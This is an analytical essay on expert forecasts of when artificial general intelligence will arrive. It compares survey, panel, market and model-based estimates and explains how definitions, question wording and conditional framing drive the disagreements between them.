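# Structured expert elicitation of AI arrival dates and the sources of disagreement

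## What an expert forecast of AI's arrival is

Structured expert elicitation means questioning experts by a set procedure and recording their beliefs as probabilities or ranges. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can yet measure. One such quantity is the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. People who have studied the question for years give dates from 2027 to the next century.

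The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts of AI progress and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. Later dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest answers on AGI.

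The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) reaches far more people. For its 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In *FAQ*, a page on the survey's methods, Grace promised results from a 2024 edition soon. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an early 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated the 2023 edition as the most recent large survey. They also give a range for the heads of AI companies, who usually offer their dates in public remarks rather than in reply to a fixed question.

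| Source | Who | When | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Six forecasters | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | The same six | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Not stated; 35–65% chance before 2028 |
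| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP's AI experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labor (FAOL): for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
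| Sarma and colleagues | Heads of leading AI companies | Early 2026 | AGI, with no shared definition | None; "one to four years" away, so about 2027–2030 |

Most of these dates depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat them. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The LEAP year is conditional on the panel coming to agree on AGI before 2100. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that science continues without disruption.

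The company row is the hardest to use. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a career-advice organisation, credits company leaders with the best view of the next generation of systems and with having been among the most accurate about recent progress. But these leaders also need to raise money, and people who doubt that AGI is near seldom end up running a company that is trying to build it. Their statements are also imprecise. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make that prediction more precise before it could be tested, then gave the precise version a chance of about 6%.

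### Why a date is shorthand for a distribution

A forecaster who gives a single year for AGI is summarizing a probability distribution, which divides 100% probability among the years in which AGI might arrive and "never". The 25% quantile is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a one-in-four chance of having arrived, and the 50% quantile, or median, is the year by which that chance reaches one in two. "Median date" here always means the 50% quantile.

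The LEAP answer shows how much goes missing when only the median survives. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Supposing that they do, the experts put 25% on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 removes the supposition:

| By the year | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Chance overall |
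|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The headline year is 2050, yet the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches one half where the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, and a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts that point at about 2057. So the single word "if" is worth some seven years. (The sum is rough, because each figure is itself a median across many experts, and no one person on the panel need hold exactly this set of beliefs.)

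The median also doesn't show the chance of early arrival. The forecast puts the chance of arrival by 2039, within thirteen years of the survey, at one in five, and for a ministry deciding whether to prepare, that number probably matters more than the 2050 median. On these figures, 2050 itself has about 2% of the conditional probability, much the same as the years on either side. The spread is lopsided, with eleven years between the 25% quantile and the median but fifteen between the median and the 75% quantile. Forecasts of AGI tend to have this shape, since arrival cannot come earlier than now and can come very late.

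The lopsidedness has misled newspapers. In a distribution with a long late tail, the single most likely year (the mode) comes before the median. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was set in 2027 because that was the modal year of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. His median had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later still. One of them, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Nine months later, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the journalists had compared an old mode with new medians, or with the output of a model run with median settings. Kokotajlo's new median, December 2030, was almost four years later than 2027 but only about two and a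 half years later than his old median.

One remedy is to give the probability that AI arrives in each of several periods. Ord's *Broad Timelines* divides an earlier distribution of Kokotajlo's by US presidential term: 28% for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Ord argues that these are very different worlds to plan for, with different governments and different public attitudes to AI, and that a forecast of "about 2031" hides those differences.

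A large survey adds a further step between people's answers and the headline year. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each ESPAI respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and pooled the curves into one. Both steps involve choices. The 2047 in the table is the year in which the pooled curve crosses 50%, and quite possibly few respondents wrote down that year or one near it.

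### How elicitation differs from polls, markets and models

An opinion poll counts how many people hold each view. In an elicitation, the questioner defines an event, asks each expert for probabilities or ranges, and often asks for their reasons too. ESPAI has features of both. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 authors, as a pollster would, and asked the 15% who replied for probabilities. A prediction market doesn't question experts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Metaculus, a forecasting website, is similar, but it pools forecasts that volunteers submit. In February 2026 its users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, on a four-part definition that includes robotics. Such a crowd updates its forecast daily, but its members choose to take part, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they tend to be unusually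 interested in AI. A trend model replaces the question with a calculation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtract one, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend until it reaches the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. If uplift is 2 today, the target is 9 and the doubling time is six months (invented figures), the remainder must grow from 1 to 8, which takes three doublings, or eighteen months.

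The boundary between models and elicitation is not firm, because people have to choose a model's target and decide how far to trust its result. In January 2026 Eli Lifland placed his median for the automation of coding about a year and a half later than his model's output, and his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model left out important ways in which AI would speed up its own development. The AI Futures rows in the table are therefore expert judgements informed by a model.

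### Four ways for two dates to differ

Even if one expert answers 2030 and another 2050, they may not disagree about AI at all.

Forecasters who disagree may have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people measure when they talk about AI timelines, including the building of a system with particular capabilities, some effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. Two people with an identical picture of the future will give different years if one is dating the system and the other its effects. The event can also shift without anyone noticing. LEAP's organisers once asked their experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick a "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. The average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a summary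 of the results, reported this as "only a 23% chance" that the scenario comes about. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could also answer 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to pick the rapid scenario. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute changed its report to match the question after critics objected.

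Even when the event is held fixed, the form of the question can change the answers. A questioner may name a year and ask for the probability that the event will have happened by then, or name a probability and ask for the year. Real respondents give different probability curves depending on which they are asked, though a perfectly consistent expert would give the same one. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this framing effect is ten to fifteen years within a single definition.

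It is not always clear whether a gap between forecasts reflects what researchers expect or how the questions were worded. The two ESPAI medians, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues treat them as different events, arguing that full automation of labor also requires economic deployment, though the survey's definition mentions only machines that could be built. The 80,000 Hours review describes the gap as puzzling, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and says respondents may not have thought the questions through, in which case most of the gap would come from the questionnaire.

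The gap between two medians can also be small compared with the uncertainty each expert reports. In the distribution that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. The middle half of the LEAP forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. The forecasts concern somewhat different events, but their ranges largely overlap, and arrival in 2045 would not greatly surprise either Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, or the typical LEAP expert.

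The remaining disagreement is about the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland, whose median was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades off. Much of their dispute seems to be about whether rising scores on AI benchmarks lead to large effects in the wider economy, and rewording the question would not settle that. People who use the same terms have smaller disagreements of the same kind. Mowshowitz adopts the AI Futures Project's term, Superhuman AI Researcher, and has read the same new evidence, but puts the probability of its arrival in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues put it above 50%.

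Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement over AGI, but that a substantial part remains even when everyone uses the same definitions and has the same information. They point to people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, who still forecast very different dates. This is plausible, but they don't quantify either part. The following sections test the four explanations in turn, starting with definitions, because nobody can tell how far experts disagree about the world until they are answering the same question.

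## What different definitions of AGI ask for

AGI forecasts involve a lot of uncertainty about both determinate facts and the meaning of words. In *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology*, Regan, Colyvan and Burgman (2002) call the first kind epistemic and the second linguistic. More data helps only with epistemic uncertainty.

Linguistic uncertainty comes in several kinds, each with its own fix. A word is vague if it has borderline cases. If AGI must do "virtually all" tasks, it is unclear whether 95% is enough, and only a number will settle that. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. Some people use "AGI" for software that does desk work and others want robots too, so a speaker has to say which they mean. A statement is underspecific if it leaves out something the listener needs. "AGI by 2030" leaves unclear whether the deadline is the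 start or the end of the year, and whether a prototype inside a company would count.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some term means. He starts from an example of William James's, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. People who agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel can still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, because they understand "go round" differently.

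His test is to ban the term. The two people then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and that would settle at least part of the original argument if they could settle it. If they find one, they have a disagreement about the world. If they can't, the argument was about the word. (Chalmers allows an exception for a few concepts so basic that no other vocabulary can replace them. AGI is not one of these, since people describe it in other terms all the time.)

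Suppose Ana says AGI will arrive by 2030 and Ben says it won't. They agree to stop using "AGI" and near-synonyms such as "human-level AI", and each describes what they expect to exist at the end of 2030. They might both expect that some company will have software that beats good accountants, lawyers and programmers at desk work, and that no robot will be able to install a kitchen. In that case they disagreed only because Ben's definition of AGI requires the robot. Or Ben might expect that AI will still lose its way on projects that last for months, while Ana expects developers to have solved that problem. This is a disagreement about the world, and it is more useful than the original one because they can collect evidence on it. Many real pairs probably disagree in both ways, with Ben requiring robots and also doubting that AI will manage long projects. If they disagree about what "beats good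 accountants" means, they stop using that phrase too and repeat the process.

*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later philosophy paper, cautions that anyone who dismisses a philosophical debate as merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because they are claiming that careful people have been arguing about nothing. Public arguments about AGI are much less careful than philosophy papers, so the claim is easier to support there, but it still has to be shown for particular people. Chalmers points out that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another, so it makes no sense to call the timelines debate as a whole "just semantics".

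### The main definitions side by side

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions that forecasters and companies use. The table shows several of them alongside the definition from LEAP's 2026 survey and Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI.

| Definition | Which tasks | Compared with whom | Physical work | Cost limit | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | "Most" of it | People in general | Not excluded | None | A system exists |
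| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | The best human professionals | No | None | A system exists |
| Cognitive test battery (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) | Tests in ten areas of cognition | A well-educated adult | No | None | A system scores high enough |
| Metaculus's "weak" and "strong" AGI | A fixed list of tests | Set test by test | In some criteria | None | A system passes |
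| HLMI in the Grace surveys | Every task | Human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people | Machines can do it |
| LEAP, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | No | Five times the human cost | A system is on sale and most of the panel agrees |
| Transformative AI | None named | Nobody | Not specified | None | Society changes as much as in the Industrial Revolution |

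OpenAI's wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. "Most" could refer to hours, wages or kinds of task, and by any of these measures physical work could determine whether AI has passed the halfway mark. Top-Expert-Dominating AI sets a much higher bar and, unusually, excludes a system that equals the experts at every existing job but can't learn a new one.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten areas from a psychological theory of human cognition and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%, with a serious weakness in long-term memory. Their definition has the advantage that one can compute a score today, but the tests don't measure job performance. A system might match a well-educated adult in all ten areas and still be worse than a specialist at any particular job, so a forecaster could reasonably expect a system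 to pass these tests years before anyone builds Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

Even researchers who survey experts use HLMI in different senses. In Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012 survey of AI researchers, the term meant a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median date was 2040. The Grace surveys use it for the much stricter condition in the table. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach the older wording to the newer survey. Language models drafted most of their review and people then checked it, but a human author could easily have made the same mistake.

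"Transformative AI" also means different things to different forecasters. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and forecasters often turn this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) uses it for AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. AI could conceivably do half of all present work while growth only doubles, which would meet the 2019 definition but not the growth threshold.

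Only some pairs of these definitions can be ordered by difficulty, and so by expected date, because AI systems tend to be excellent at some things and poor at others. Sarma and colleagues note that a system could be good enough across many fields to meet an economic definition and still lack the ability to form and pursue its own goals, which other definitions treat as the essence of AGI. Others define AGI by the automation of AI research or of science generally, and a system might be able to run most of a laboratory before it could do some ordinary jobs, such as running a hotel's front desk.

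### A twenty-year spread from one set of beliefs

Several of the definitions differ less in what AI can do than in how far it has spread. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** people use that ability in widely available products or in their ordinary work.
- **Social transformation:** the effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure.

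Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

How far apart the stages will be is an empirical question. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Capable AI might also help with its own deployment. People who agree about when the capability will arrive can therefore differ by decades over when the later stages will follow, and more precise definitions would not resolve this disagreement.

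A hypothetical forecaster might expect expert-level cognitive AI in 2030, and expect it to become affordable in 2032, machines that can also do physical work in 2040, and wide adoption in 2050. The same forecaster could then give a date for AGI as early as 2030 or as late as 2050, depending on which of these the definition requires.

| What the questioner means by AGI | Her answer |
|---|---|
| AI that matches experts at cognitive tasks | 2030 |
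| The same, at an affordable price | 2032 |
| AI that does physical work as well | 2040 |
| AI in wide use across the economy | 2050 |

Four journalists who interviewed her using different definitions of AGI could print dates twenty years apart. Chalmers has a version of his test for this situation, the subscript gambit, in which people replace the disputed word with numbered terms, here AGI₁ to AGI₄, and ask about each. Four people who shared all of her beliefs but each used the definition in a different row of the table would disagree about when AGI will arrive, then agree on all four dates once they used the numbered terms.

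Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. Suppose that she uses "AGI" for machines that also do physical work, and gives 2040. A colleague who uses it for cognitive AI alone also gives 2040, because he expects much slower progress. A survey that didn't define the word would record them as agreeing, though they are ten years apart on cognitive AI. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement. It is probably harder to notice than a verbal dispute, because people are less likely to question answers that match.

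The right definition of AGI depends on the decision the forecast will inform. Rules against dangerous uses of AI need to be ready when AI becomes capable of them, whereas retraining programmes can wait for signs of an effect on jobs. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

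### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter. In a court or a contract, the meaning of a term can settle who goes to prison or who gets paid. Wording matters in the same way in a resolution rule, the stated test by which people will judge a forecast true or false.

Metaculus writes its rules as lists of tests that a system must pass. Anyone can check the result, but the list inevitably covers less than people mean by AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes such forecasts earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, because a narrow definition is easier to meet. In the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead kept a broad definition and had the panel judge whether it was met.

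Respondents were asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that can do most non-physical work better than a strong professional. In each mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human work.

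The definition sets the bar at professionals' performance in 2025, so the bar won't rise as people get better at working with AI. It allows AI to fail at some tasks within an occupation but doesn't exempt any occupation. AI may fail at a tenth of what a notary does, but if it fails at a fifth, AGI hasn't arrived, however well AI does in other occupations. The price limit is much looser than in the Grace surveys, where machines have to be cheaper than people. An unreleased model doesn't count, though a developer might keep one in-house for some time for legal or strategic reasons.

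The experts' median answer to this question is 2050, or about 2057 after accounting for the 20% chance they assign to no such vote happening before 2100. Superforecasters also put that chance at 20%.

The 2057 date is approximate for two reasons. The probability per year is probably falling by the 2050s, so the true date would be slightly earlier than a straight line gives. More seriously, the calculation multiplies medians, and the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Take three invented experts whose chances of a vote before 2100 are 100%, 80% and 60%, and whose conditional chances by 2050 are 30%, 80% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the experts' overall chances are 30%, 64% and 30%, with a median of 30%. The correct method would be to multiply each panelist's two answers and then take the median.

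A footnote in the institute's post defines the threshold differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from the 90th percentile to top human performance, drops the price limit and the vote, and would allow the system to fall short in a whole occupation. Some of these changes would make the AGI date later and others earlier, so the 2050 date can't be converted from one wording to the other. The panelists presumably answered the longer version, since the post presents the results under it, so a reader who relied on the footnote would misunderstand what the 2050 date refers to.

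Chalmers's test can be applied to two real groups. In November 2026 the AI Futures forecasters put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, while LEAP's figures imply only about a 20% chance of a favourable vote by 2039. Some of this gap isn't disagreement, because the AI Futures group assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, it had six more months of evidence, and LEAP's event also requires a price limit, a product on sale and a majority of the panel. But LEAP's event only requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional, which is easier than beating the best. If the definitions alone explained the gap, it would typically take more than a decade for a system that already outdid the world's top experts to be released, meet the price limit and win the vote. That seems a long time for software, so the two groups more likely expect different things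 to happen.

### The 23% that was not a probability

Using a panel's verdict also has complications. LEAP encountered them in its first wave, in 2025, when the experts' 23% for the "rapid progress" scenario was published as a probability.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
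- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked for the share, but a footnote in its report described something closer to the question about the panel's choice. The main text presented the answer as the likelihood of rapid progress.

These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel would pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress had been rapid and 20% of the time if it had not. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" should then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. To calculate the expected share of panelists who choose "rapid", titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 would choose it if progress had been rapid and 11 if it had not. (The post has 13 in one place, but its results follow from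 11.) The expected number is about 20 people, or 35% of the panel.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalised the square of each error, so the best answer was the average. If it had penalised the absolute error, the best answer would have been the median, which in this example is 11 people, or about 20%, because the low outcome is more likely. An expert who believed 23% could therefore correctly answer 36%, 35% or 20%, and nobody can work backwards from a published 23% without knowing what each expert thought of the other panelists. The numbers coincide only for an expert who expects the panel to be unanimous and always right.

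The experts may not have answered the question they were asked. It ran to three and a half pages, including descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to having misread it. titotal argues that if the report's writers could confuse the three questions, many respondents probably did too.

The institute corrected its report but defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas a vote yields a number that researchers can score. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the format separates an expert's own stubbornness from their view of their peers, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict accurately what everyone else will say. Karger also argued that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence.

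titotal accepted that the error, in one question out of eighteen, doesn't sink the report, but was not persuaded about the format, and the objection looks right. An expert may answer 50% because rapid progress looks like an even bet, or because the panelists seem likely to choose at random, and one number can't tell these apart. The proposed remedy is to ask outright how likely rapid progress is, even though nobody can score the answer, and then to add one or two scoreable questions about the panel.

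The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this because it asks how likely it is that a majority will agree AGI has arrived, not how large the share who agree will be. But panelists still have to forecast when people will agree, which may be later than when AGI arrives. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but expects colleagues to argue until 2045 about whether it has arrived, should answer 2045.

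### Asking about several thresholds

A questioner can ask about several increasingly demanding definitions instead of choosing one. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors did this in the summer of 2018 with people attending three AI conferences. Without using the term AGI, they asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people now do for pay, at least as well as a typical person. For the 90% and 99% definitions, they also distinguished a collection of specialised systems from a single broad one. For each definition, respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

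| Share of paid tasks | Done by | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many systems together | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 2028 |
| 90% | Many systems together | 10 | 25 | 50 | 2043 |
| 90% | One broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | About 2050 |
| 99% | Many systems together | 25 | 50 | 99 | 2068 |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 2068 |

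The median date is forty years later for 99% of tasks than for 50%, even though the same people answered in the same format. This is evidence that thresholds alone can produce a large part of the range in AGI forecasts. Moving from 50% to 90% of tasks adds fifteen years, and moving from 90% to 99% adds another twenty-five, so a word like "virtually" in a definition can shift the forecast by decades.

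Thresholds don't fully explain the differences between forecasts, though. The 2018 respondents expected AI to be able to do 90% of all paid tasks, including physical ones, by 2043. Eight years later, LEAP's experts gave a later date, 2050, even though their question left out physical work. LEAP's bar is higher in other ways, since it compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional rather than a typical person.

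A ladder also makes for a long questionnaire. Five rungs with three answers each require fifteen numbers, in addition to the other questions. Of the 203 people who responded, 164 finished. Seven of these left blanks or gave dates in an impossible order on at least one rung. Another fifteen gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues read as "never". All fifteen did so for the 99% rungs, but only five for the 50% rung. The researchers had to leave out the "never" answers because they couldn't fit a curve to them. This removed the most sceptical answers from the highest rungs, so the dates for those rungs look somewhat earlier than the full group believed.

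A more basic problem is that nobody can measure whether AI has reached these thresholds. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five years ended in 2023, but no one counts all the tasks that people do for pay, so the 40% forecast can't be checked. The answers are also slightly inconsistent. A share that goes from 40% after five years to 60% after ten should pass 50% after seven or eight, but when asked how many years it would take to reach 50%, the median respondent said ten.

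## How the wording of a question moves the answer

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents gave slightly different dates depending on whether they forecast a share of tasks or a number of years. To measure how much the form of a question affects the date, a researcher has to put different versions to people with the same beliefs. The ESPAI survey does this on a large scale. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time.

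### Who answers, and which questions they see

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues (earlier editions used two) and found email addresses for 92% of them. Some addresses no longer worked, which left 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 answered at least one question. AI Impacts first offered payment to one random group of about a thousand and none to another, then compared the response rates and offered everyone $50.

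The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people who worry about AI had no special reason to reply. Grace reports that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Women and authors with more than 1,000 citations both took part at about two-thirds of the average rate. Their lower participation could shift the survey's dates a little, but it can't explain a difference between two versions of the same question, because AI Impacts assigns the versions at random.

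In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and another 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation. AI Impacts separately split all respondents in half by answer format and kept each person on the same format throughout. One half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

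This produces four large groups that should have nearly the same beliefs about AI, so if their answers differ by decades, the difference comes from the questionnaire.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 results, give these median dates for three editions:

| Edition | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
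| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the year after ChatGPT came out. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) first moved later, then much earlier. The raw answers also changed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. By 2023 these figures had fallen to 40, 70 and 100.

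AI Impacts fielded the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" may not apply to every question. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, while the pooled 2023 answer was about 2050.

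*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the forecasts of 296 researchers surveyed in 2019. The survey went back to people who had answered in 2016, which no earlier survey of AI progress had done. Its results are not quite comparable with the others in this series because it asked about machines that can collectively do *almost* all economically relevant tasks. The paper calls this "human-level machine intelligence" and uses the abbreviation HLMI for both this definition and the stricter ESPAI one. Dates can move so far between 90% and 99% of tasks that a reader who plots the two on one graph could mistake the effect of the wording for a change in researchers' views.

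### The argument that HLMI and FAOL are the same event

If the 69-year gap is a framing effect, the argument for that runs as follows:

1. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one large task.
2. Once HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. So machines can then do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is FAOL.
4. FAOL therefore can't come later than HLMI, and anyone's chance of FAOL by a given year should be at least as high as their chance of HLMI by that year.
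5. The people who answered about FAOL gave dates decades later, though only chance separated them from the people who answered about HLMI.
6. So the gap comes from the questions.

The fifth step is very well supported. The groups are large, and the gap appears in the raw answers in all three editions, before any curve fitting. On the year form, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance of arriving within 70 years. On the probability form, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

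The first step, which 80,000 Hours takes for granted, is easier to dispute. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable in the 2024 preprint of their paper. Someone who reads "task" may picture a piece of work with a clear beginning and end, like translating a document, while "occupation" may suggest years of deciding what to do next and taking the blame when it goes wrong. Strictly, "every task" covers all of that too, since human workers run hospital departments, but people don't go through every task before they answer.

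Other answers in the survey suggest that the HLMI group was thinking of fairly typical tasks. AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific milestones. The pooled answers gave an even chance of AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing open problems within 27. HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at every task, reached an even chance at 24 years. HLMI doesn't require solving the open problems, since a machine could be better than human mathematicians without solving them. Still, a forecaster who is unsure about thousands of tasks should expect machines to master the last of them well after any particular hard one, and the HLMI estimate is only two years later than the one for proving theorems.

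### What else could explain the gap

The authors say they don't know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they offer several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group could allow for wars and collapses.

The sentence probably accounts for only a small part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The pooled chance of HLMI by 2051 is slightly above 50%, while the pooled chance of FAOL is 20%. If the sentence explained the whole difference, respondents would have to expect at least a 60% chance of a disruption that stops automation by 2051, leaving at most a 40% chance of avoiding one, because 40% of 50% is 20%. In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%,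 depending on the wording. Other kinds of disaster are possible, but they seem unlikely to make up the rest.

The questions that came before FAOL look more important. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen, before giving a date for all occupations. By then they each had a hard case in mind, and FAOL can't happen before the hardest case is automated. The HLMI group did no similar exercise.

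The preprint mentions two more possibilities that came up when the team tested the questions on people. Grace describes asking testers to say aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the survey. One possibility is that respondents include physical work when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks. The hard cases that people named give this only limited support. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts and media with 39. If the FAOL group had mainly been picturing roofers and plumbers, we would expect construction or repair work in the top five. AI researchers may just find it easy to imagine AI replacing other workers before them.

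The other possibility is that respondents dated the adoption of AI, which could lag behind its abilities. Patients may insist on a human doctor, and the law may require a licensed pharmacist to sign for a drug. The question excludes jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". But people miss instructions. Even Sarma and colleagues, reviewers who had time to study the definition, took FAOL to require economic deployment, so researchers filling in a questionnaire for $50 could have done the same.

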